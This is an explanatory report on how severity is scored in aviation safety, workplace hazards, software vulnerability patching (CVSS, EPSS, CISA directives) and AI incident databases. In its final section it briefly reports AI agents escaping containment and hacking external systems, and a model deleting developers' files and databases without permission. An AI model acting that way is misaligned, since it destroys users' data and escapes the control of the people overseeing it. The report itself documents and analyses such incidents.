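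Each question has four possible answers. For the question about barriers, the answers range from "effective", which typically means there were several good safeguards, to "not effective". In *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Chakib (2021) explains that "not effective" means the accident happened or only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented it. The rater ignores barriers that had already failed. The two answers select a cell in a grid, with a value from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500 for the worst. Events in red cells require an immediate investigation, those in yellow cells require a closer look, and those in green cells go into the database. The scale therefore determines how much attention the airline gives an event and does not stop any flights.

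The EU made its own version compulsory for national aviation authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), which applies from 2021 and replaces much of the rater's discretion with fixed rules:

1. The rater chooses the most likely type of accident, such as a collision on the runway.
2. The type of accident and the number of people who could have died give a severity letter: X for more than 100, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one and E for none.
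3. The rater goes through eight barriers in order, finds the one that stopped the accident, and adds up its weight and the weights of any later barriers that remained.
4. The total, from 0 to 18, converts into a barrier score from 0 (no barriers left) to 9.
5. The letter and the barrier score together give a colour and a number.

Suppose an airliner with 180 seats is accelerating for take-off when a maintenance van drives onto the runway. No alarm sounds and the pilots see the van late, but they brake hard and stop just short of it. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, so the event gets the lowest level on a scale of actual severity, or does not count at all.

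Under the ERCS, the accident would have been a runway collision involving an aircraft with more than 100 potential passengers, so the letter is X. The barriers score as follows:

| Barrier | Weight | Status | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Did not stop the event | 0 |
| Planning | 2 | Did not stop the event | 0 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 | Did not stop the event | 0 |
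| Awareness of the situation | 2 | Did not stop the event | 0 |
| Warning systems | 3 | Did not stop the event | 0 |
| Late recovery | 1 | Stopped the accident | 1 |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| Low energy | 1 | Does not apply to runway collisions | 0 |

The total is 2, which gives a barrier score of 1. The event is therefore X1, a red event with a value of 100,000. A vehicle that dents a parked airliner in an accident that could not have killed anyone scores E0, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000, because the accident happened and no barriers remained. Scoring by potential severity and barriers therefore counts the van on the runway 100 times as much as the dent, even though the dent is the worse actual outcome.

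A catastrophe that occurs, X0, has a value of 1,000,000, and each additional barrier point divides the value by 10. If the values stand for expected harm, they imply that an X1 event has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a catastrophe and an X3 event has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The regulation sets the barrier weights and the tenfold steps without citing accident data.

Adding the values over a year gives a figure closer to total risk, because the sum reflects how often events happen as well as how close each one came to an accident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets rules for converting scores from other schemes, including ERC, so that authorities can pool them. But a single X1 event outweighs 99 yellow X3 events in the sum, so an error in one rating could produce an apparent national trend.

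### Where two raters could part ways

Judging what could have happened is harder than recording what did. ERC raters look for the "most credible" accident and ERCS raters for the "worst likely" one, and an optimistic rater may interpret either phrase differently from a pessimistic one. The ERCS leaves less to judgment by tying potential deaths to the size of the aircraft. This should make the letters more consistent, but also cruder. A van that strays in front of an airliner rolling at walking pace gets the same X as one that crosses during take-off. For large airliners, most types of serious event start at X, so differences in their scores have to come almost entirely from the barriers.

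This step again depends on the rater's judgement. Suppose a warning had sounded in the control tower at about the moment the pilots saw the van. One rater credits the pilots, as before, and scores the event X1. Another credits the warning system, which adds three points to the remaining two. The total of 5 gives a barrier score of 3, so the event becomes X3. The same facts now produce a yellow event worth 1,000 instead of a red one worth 100,000.

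A small assumption can also change the score. If the second rater decides that luck would not have helped, the total drops to 4 and the event becomes X2, which is red again and worth 10,000. Raters also know that everyone walked away, which may lead them to judge the barriers to be stronger than they were, much as outcome bias affected judgments of medical decisions in the hospital experiments.

ICAO argues that experts who rate the remaining barriers are less subjective than people who estimate likelihood on an ordinary risk matrix. That is plausible, since the experts are discussing an alarm that actually occurred, but the guidance reports no kappa or other measure of agreement to support it. Its authors list other weaknesses. The method treats an accident as a linear chain of failures, which fits poorly with accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system. The working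 group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the process since 2010.

### Rating the energy instead

Workplace researchers have tried to reduce the imagination required by measuring the energy in a hazard. An injury happens when the body absorbs more energy than it can withstand, so a heavy load high above a walkway is dangerous before it falls. For a falling object, the energy in joules is roughly its mass in kilograms × 9.8 × the height in metres. For a moving vehicle, it is half the mass times the square of the speed in metres per second:

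| Hazard | Approximate energy |
|---|---|
| A 1 kg hammer falls 2 metres | 20 joules |
| An 80 kg worker falls 2 metres | 1,600 joules |
| A 1,500 kg van travels at 20 km/h | 23,000 joules |

Scoring severity by energy is attractive for a gate because a supervisor can estimate the energy before work starts. In *Energy-based safety risk assessment*, Hallowell, Alexander and Gambatese (2017) estimated the energy involved in past construction injuries and found that it helped predict how severe they were.

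Injury data can show how severe an injury is likely to be once energy reaches a person, but not how often that will happen. The amount of energy at the source is also an imperfect guide to severity. A hammer that falls 20 metres has only about 200 joules but can kill a person without a helmet, while a worker may survive a fall involving several times as much energy.

The Construction Safety Research Alliance, the group that published the TRIR study, has since developed high-energy control assessments, which account for safeguards. An observer visits a site, looks for hazards with enough energy to kill or seriously injure, and records how many have an adequate safeguard. A trench without supports counts against the site even if it has never collapsed. The INGAA Foundation's *Implementation of LSI* (2024), guidance for companies that build American gas pipelines, added these assessments in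 August 2024.

An observer may find dozens of high-energy hazards in a month, so a single observation has little effect on the result, whereas one unlucky cut can sharply change the roofing firm's injury rate. The larger sample does not show whether contractors who do well in these assessments go on to have fewer deaths, which is hard to test because deaths are rare.

### When a near miss reassures

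All these methods rely on people treating a near miss as bad news, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often treat it as good news. In one experiment, participants tended to judge the manager of a space mission that narrowly escaped failure through luck about as favourably as one whose mission succeeded without trouble, and more favourably than one whose mission failed.

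In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. All of them had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who also learned of near misses, in which earlier drives in similar conditions had ended safely, felt the danger was smaller and were more willing to take the risk.

Safe escapes can be evidence of low risk if nobody knows the odds. A hundred dangerous crossings without a collision suggest that the chance of a collision is well below 10%. But the participants already knew the odds, so the escapes should have had little effect on their judgment. An airline could make the same mistake with its scores. After 20 events in which pilots braked in time, managers may conclude that late braking is a dependable safeguard, even though the ERCS gives it the lowest possible weight.

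Formal scoring may help here, because an X1 score appears in red on a safety manager's screen even if the crew felt calm afterwards. But someone has to report the event first, and crews who regard it as a success have little reason to.

### Whether the scores forecast accidents

There is little direct evidence that scores based on potential harm forecast accidents. The mining data provide the most direct test, because Yorio and Moore followed the same mines from year to year and included those where nothing happened. Even there, each additional dangerous event without injury raised the odds of a death by only 2% at mines with similar hours and injury counts, and nobody had scored those events by what could credibly have happened or what barriers remained. The energy study concerns how severe an injury is once it has occurred.

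Neither the European aviation regulation nor ICAO's guidance cites a test of whether high-scoring events are followed by more accidents. ICAO restricts ERC to events that have already happened and calls it "not valid for proactive risk assessments". The same working group designed a separate method for future operations, called Safety Issue Risk Assessment, in which analysts also estimate how often the triggering event will occur.

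An airline that uses ERC to choose which of last month's events to investigate is within those limits. If it used the scores to decide which routes to fly next month, it would need new evidence. The tenfold steps in the European scheme make it possible to test its scores against outcomes. If an X1 event has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a catastrophe, Europe should see about one catastrophe for every nine X1 events that end safely. If catastrophes are much rarer than that, the scheme greatly overstates the danger of its red events, although it might still rank them correctly.

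## Software vulnerability scores and the order of patching

Security researchers can test a severity score far more thoroughly than airlines can, because they have scores for hundreds of thousands of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and records of which ones attackers later exploited. The usual score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), maintains it.

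CVSS rates software flaws, whereas the hospital and aviation scales rate incidents. Analysts normally assign the score before they know of any attack, so they have no outcome to bias them, but also no evidence of whether an attack will come.

### Scoring one flaw

Most published CVSS scores are base scores, which cover only the features of the flaw itself. Suppose a web application has a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary user account take over the server. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions:

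| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Not very | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | An ordinary account | 0.62 |
| Does anyone else have to act, such as by clicking a link? | No | 0.85 |
| How much secrecy could the system lose? | A lot | 0.56 |
| How much could the attacker alter? | A lot | 0.56 |
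| How much could the attacker shut down? | A lot | 0.56 |
| Could the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | No | Decides which formula applies |

The first four values give a score for how easy the attack would be, and the next three a score for its impact:

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 \approx 2.84$$

$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.56)^3\right) \approx 5.87$$

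The sum is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and those from 9.0 are "critical", so this flaw is just short of critical. The same flaw would score 9.8 if the attacker did not need an account. The exploitability part measures how easy an attack would be, not how likely anyone is to attempt one.

If the analyst answers the last question in the table by saying that the harm could reach beyond the web application, a different formula applies and the score rises from 8.8 to 9.9. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a real flaw, CVE-2025-68613, that received both scores. One organisation scored it 9.9, and the US National Vulnerability Database later scored it 8.8.

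CVSS uses a formula to calculate a score from answers to fixed questions, but analysts have to use judgment to answer them, and they often disagree. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those gave different severity ratings.

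### From severity levels to known attacks

Many organisations use CVSS as a gate by setting a patching deadline for each severity level, or by patching everything that scores 7 or more. In 2019, for example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 19-02, which gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical in internet-connected systems and 30 days to fix those rated high.

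In 2021 CISA added a second gate, BOD 22-01, and kept the older directive in force. BOD 22-01 was based on a new Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue when it has evidence that attackers have exploited or specifically targeted the flaw, and when clear guidance on fixing it exists. Agencies generally had two weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw in the catalogue, whatever its CVSS score. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines.

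In June 2026 CISA revoked both directives and replaced them with BOD 26-04, as Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. They ask whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. The answers lead to these deadlines, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws:

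| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

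Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can change the deadline for patching the same flaw by taking the system off the internet. If the flaw is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, but attacks on it are hard to automate, this extends the deadline from 3 days to 14.

*CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date to make its matching rules compulsory (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA has also stopped publishing a weekly bulletin based on CVSS scores.

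The catalogue records past attacks, so the new gate still relies partly on retrospective information. This should work better than it does with hospital incidents, because the same flaw may exist on thousands of computers, and an attack on one shows that somebody has a working method for attacking the others.

### Severity as a forecast of attacks

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that they had left alone, a method doctors had used to link smoking with lung cancer. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published code demonstrating an attack was a better warning sign, and the sale of an attack on criminal markets was better still.

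FIRST now also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, introduced its third version and compared it with other ways of choosing what to patch. They applied each rule to the flaws known on 1 December 2022 and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the following 30 days. In this field, "coverage" means sensitivity and "efficiency" means positive predictive value:

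| Rule | Share of all flaws to patch | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same number of flaws | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Patching a random 15% of flaws would cover about 15% of those that attackers target. CVSS therefore did about twice as well as chance in this test, and EPSS about six times as well. Lowering the CVSS threshold to 7 raised coverage to 82.1% but required patching 58.1% of all flaws. Jacobs and colleagues cite research showing that companies typically managed to fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month.

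More than half of the flaws in the KEV catalogue faced new attacks within the month, compared with about 4% of all flaws. Past exploitation therefore strongly predicted further exploitation, but the catalogue left out most of the flaws under attack.

Later versions of EPSS have kept a similar lead over CVSS. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, the company that develops the model, reports that patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 50.7% of flaws, with an efficiency of about 6%. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of flaws, with an efficiency of 47%. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

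All these results reflect a low base rate of attacks. Jacobs and colleagues found recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws (6.4%) between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a figure of about 5% to 7%.

### What a 30-day probability means

The first version of EPSS was a model fitted in a spreadsheet that used 16 facts about a flaw to predict whether it would be exploited within a year. The third version uses 1,477 facts, including the software's maker, words in the flaw's description, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter, published attack code and the answers to the CVSS questions. It combines a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

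EPSS is trained on data from sensors that security organisations run on networks around the world. A flaw counts as exploited on a given day if any sensor detects an attempt to exploit it, even if the attempt fails or the target does not have the flaw. An EPSS score of 10% therefore means a 10% chance that at least one of these sensors will record an attempt in the next 30 days. It is not the chance that an attacker will break into a particular company.

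Jacobs and colleagues tested the calibration of these probabilities and found that they closely matched the observed frequencies. They also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack and 0 for none), so lower is better. EPSS scored 0.016, while forecasting the base rate of about 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04.

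The sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a detection rule, and they detect attacks over the internet better than attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. Their data also do not distinguish criminals from researchers testing for the flaw. EPSS may therefore suit a company with many public websites better than a hospital concerned about its infusion pumps.

An analyst at CERT/CC advises organisations to consider carefully whether EPSS is meant for them, which can be hard to tell. The analyst also objects to FIRST calling EPSS open, because only a handful of people can access its code and data. Outsiders have to rely on the performance figures the developers release, though the analyst considers these fairly good.

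### Scores before the first known attack

An EPSS score can rise because an attack has already become public. The KEV catalogue is one of the model's inputs, so a high score after a flaw enters the catalogue is not evidence that EPSS predicted the attack. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) warns that evaluations can exaggerate accuracy by using information from after the decision.

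Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, avoided this problem by using scores from before each flaw entered the catalogue. Of 57 recent flaws with CVSS scores of 9 or more, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores until they were added. Another six had EPSS scores near 36%, the threshold in the table above, and those scores jumped the day after the flaws were added. More than two thirds of all 250 flaws added between March 2023 and July 2024 had EPSS scores below 36% just before they were added.

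The scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous a flaw is. Parla reports that the score for Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging tool, fell by more than 30 points when an attack module disappeared from a public toolkit. It recovered about 25 days later when the module returned, although the flaw had not changed. This happened with the second version of EPSS, so newer versions may be more stable.

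Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found a similar pattern in the whole catalogue. Of the 1,226 flaws it then held, only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% in any monthly snapshot before being added, and 22.4% had no earlier score. They also compared four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws. Pairs of systems agreed about as often as chance would predict (kappa was close to zero), and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

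The low kappas are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. A severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attackers, so a severity score and a probability of exploitation should often disagree. The catalogue results also leave out every flaw that attackers ignored. If attacks are rare, a well-calibrated model will assign low probabilities to many flaws that attackers later exploit. EPSS can still be useful if it ranks those flaws above most others. Of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, 12 had CVSS scores of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600.

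Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a fairer comparison. They reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication, removed flaws already in the catalogue, and let each system select 5% of the rest. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the catalogue in the next 180 days:

| Flaws published | Number selected by each system | Later entered KEV | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
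|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS was clearly better in the 2025 group, but the second group is too small to show which system was better. Together, the two systems missed more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue in each period. Even in the 2025 group, fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected later entered the catalogue.

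CVSS also had a problem with ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, the score for any flaw that is easy to attack over a network without an account and gives the attacker full control. There were only 1,678 places for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the flaws published earliest, but CVSS could have found anywhere from three to nine, depending on which ones they chose. The result also depended on scores from organisations other than the National Vulnerability Database, which supplied most of them. Without those scores, CVSS would have found one flaw in the first period and none in the second.

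Waiting 30 days for better information delays decisions on flaws that enter the catalogue sooner. By then, 92 flaws from the 2025 group had entered it, more than twice as many as entered in the next 180 days. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test seven days after publication, EPSS flagged 23 of 60 flaws and CVSS flagged 14.

The measured performance of EPSS also depends heavily on what counts as exploitation. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) used software vendors' reports of attacks instead of network sensors. EPSS's efficiency was 4.9%, compared with 45.5% in earlier research, while the KEV catalogue covered 86.7% of exploited flaws, compared with 5.9%. Sensors detect many crude attempts against old flaws, while vendors report attacks they have confirmed. A company has to decide which kind of attack it wants to prevent before it can say which gate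 is more accurate.

The catalogue is also an incomplete record of attacks. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in it, compared with 4,599 in a list from VulnCheck, a private security company. Some apparent false alarms in tests based on the catalogue may therefore be flaws that attackers did exploit.

### Why impact still matters

The main defence of CVSS is that it was never meant to forecast attacks. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs* describes its purpose as communicating technical impact, and Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* treats it as a measure of how bad a flaw could be in theory. CVSS also has optional metrics for current threats and for the affected system's importance to its owner. Most studies test only the base score, which leaves these out, because organisations publish that score and many companies use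 it. The defence supports the scale's design, but it does not justify patching flaws in order of base score.

EPSS estimates how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited, but not how much damage an attack would do. To calculate expected harm, a company needs both estimates and some knowledge of its own systems.

Suppose a company has two flaws to patch. Flaw A has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 1%. Flaw B has the scores that CVE-2025-68613 had 30 days after publication, which were 8.8 and 63.8%. The company estimates that if attackers start exploiting either flaw somewhere, there is a 5% chance that they will successfully attack the company within the month. The expected harm depends on where the flaws are:

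| | Flaw A, on the payroll server | Flaw B, on the customer website | Flaw B, on a test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Chance of exploitation somewhere | 1% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Chance of a successful attack on the company, if so | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Damage from an attack | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm over 30 days | $1,000 | $15,950 | $319 |

If flaw B is on the customer website, the company should fix it first, even though CVSS ranks flaw A higher. If flaw B is only on a test machine, flaw A is more urgent, even though attackers are much less likely to exploit it. Ranking by EPSS alone would wrongly put flaw B first in this second case.

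The company cannot simply multiply the CVSS score by the EPSS score, because CVSS scores, like many severity levels, are not proportional to damage. The two CVSS scores in the example differ by only about 11%, while the damage differs by a factor of 4 or 200.

Severity order would have been a poor guide for CVE-2025-68613. A week after publication, the vulnerability ranked in the top 5% under both CVSS and EPSS, although its estimated chance of exploitation under EPSS was only 3.5%. By day 30, its CVSS score had been revised to 8.8, which put it outside the top 5% by severity, but it was still in the top 5% under EPSS. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026.

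BOD 26-04 combines likelihood and impact without calculating expected harm. If a flaw gives an attacker total rather than partial control, this changes what an agency must do in five of the eight possible combinations of the other criteria, usually by shortening the deadline. But the criteria do not include how much the agency depends on the system. Mascellino quotes a security executive who makes the same point, that knowing about exploitation is not enough because the flaw also has to matter "in your environment".

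### Attacks with the help of AI

When CISA (2026) announced the directive, it warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version, and AI could speed up that work.

Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, reports an estimate from the security company Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026. The comparison can mislead if it groups flaws by year of disclosure. No flaw disclosed in 2026 can yet have taken 840 days to be exploited, so the 2026 figure would include only flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

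Heaton also cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords as a starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years. The median time organisations took to patch flaws also rose, from 32 to 43 days, so slower patching could have contributed to the increase in exploitation even if attackers were no faster.

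Martinuz and Ceravolo followed each flaw for about the same time, so their data allow a more careful comparison. Of the flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, about 0.34% entered the KEV catalogue within 187 days, compared with 0.28% of those published from January to March 2026. The share of these entries added within a week of publication rose from 54% to 63%, but the second group has only 43 entries, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

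The number of newly published flaws rose more clearly, from about 138 a day to 181. These data show more flaws to sort through, but they do not show that a given flaw is more likely to enter the catalogue. They do not cover flaws published since March 2026, and the catalogue does not record whether attackers used AI.

In one example of the new deadlines, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear at the time (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026).

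AI could also change the answers the new gate depends on. If better tools let attackers automate an attack that once needed a skilled person, the deadline for a flaw that gives total control of an exposed system would fall from 14 days to 3, even if no one had exploited it yet. Agencies would have to notice the change and update their answer. EPSS updates its scores daily, but its model is trained on past attacks, so its probabilities could be too low until developers retrain it on the new ones.

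## Severity ratings in AI incident databases

Researchers can look up the many software flaws that nobody attacked, but no similar record exists for AI. AI incident databases record cases in which something went wrong or nearly did. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to rate the severity of those cases, and one proposal for international escalation rules already relies on such ratings.

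### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes reports from the public, which its editors review before adding them. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so unproven accusations and near misses can count (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The database held 759 incidents in September 2024 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number at about 1,600.

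The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that looks for events in the news instead. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news-tracking company groups articles about the same happening into events, and the monitor retrieves those that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Language models label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. If the articles get different labels, the most common one wins.
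3. Another model writes a title, a summary and a severity label from three articles by prominent outlets.
4. The same model checks for similar events already in the monitor and groups those that belong together.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. The paper adds higher levels for actual harm ("serious AI incident" and "AI disaster") and for potential harm ("serious AI hazard"). Between 10 and 30 events pass the filter each day, based on two figures the OECD gives.

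The label depends on how journalists wrote about an event as well as on what happened. In August 2026 the monitor carried two entries, dated the same day, about AI agents that had hacked into other organisations' systems. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) focuses on potential dangers in its explanation and mentions a lack of realised harm. The OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) describes the hacking as a direct harm. A language model wrote both explanations, and each is a fair reading of the article it was based on.

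Incidents are also hard to count. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about a lawsuit or an inquiry is likely to become a separate incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, uses a language model to find duplicates. The model has to keep uncertain matches separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it makes the total more likely to be too high than too low.

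### From news story to severity level

Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC had a severity field in September 2024. But the AIID hosted a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group. The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the classification systems hosted by the AIID to the whole database.

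The MIT AI Incident Tracker fills this gap by having a language model rate incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten come from CSET's framework, and the tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. An incident gets a level in every category, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

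Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, gives thresholds from an adapted version of the scale, which Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of experts:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
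| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilisational |

The table lists deaths and dollars side by side, but the ratio between them is inconsistent. The line between levels 3 and 4 falls at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. The line between levels 4 and 5 falls at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Mylius, who built the original tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that a level in one category is not meant to equal the same level in another.

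GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, deleted developers' files and databases without permission. Several developers reported this, and news outlets covered it. In the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, the language model that classified the incident labeled the harm as economic or property damage and the severity as "AI incident", the lowest of the three levels for actual harm. The explanation it generated was that the harm was "realized and significant" and that GPT-5.6 had played a pivotal part.

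Mylius describes how the MIT tool would have handled a story like this in 2025. A language model first summarises the reports and lists the harms they mention. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The rating for deleted files would therefore depend mostly on the size of the loss. On the thresholds above, the same command run by an AI model could cause a negligible loss of less than $10,000 for a developer who restored a backup within the hour, or a substantial loss of several million dollars for a company that lost its customer records for good.

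The actual ratings also focus on outcomes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few from the tracker's June 2026 data. Incident 2 in the AIID, which harmed warehouse workers in 2018, is rated 2 for direct physical harm. Incident 3, which harmed airline passengers and crew the same year, is rated 4. Both are rated 1 for malicious content. The tracker's thresholds probably differ from those in the table, at least for direct financial harm, since ten incidents are rated 5 in that category and it is hard to think of ten AI incidents that each cost over $100 billion.

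### How reliable the ratings are

Mylius reported in April 2025 that, in spot checks, ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents and by more in a few. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording, such as harm to democratic norms, than in those with numbers.

Most incidents have the lowest rating in most categories, so a tool can have an error rate near 20% without distinguishing severe incidents from minor ones. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues examined are rated 1. A tool that rated every incident 1 would match 78% of those ratings.

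The MIT AI Risk Initiative later stated that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promised an article with the evidence. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this agreement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents for 10 types of harm, then resolved their disagreements. The researchers compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed ratings.

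The two reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31, a little higher than the Korean nurses' 0.21 on hospital incidents. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31, which supports the statement on this small sample, but 0.31 is a low standard to meet.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose one reviewer rates an incident 1, the other rates it 3, and they settle on 2. Their ratings were two points apart, but each was only one point from the consensus. A model as erratic as one reviewer would therefore tend to agree with the consensus more than the reviewers agreed with each other. A fairer test would compare the model and a third expert with the same consensus.

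The pilot's 100 severity ratings also come from only 10 incidents, so a single confusing report could affect several ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. It is also considering a change of model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

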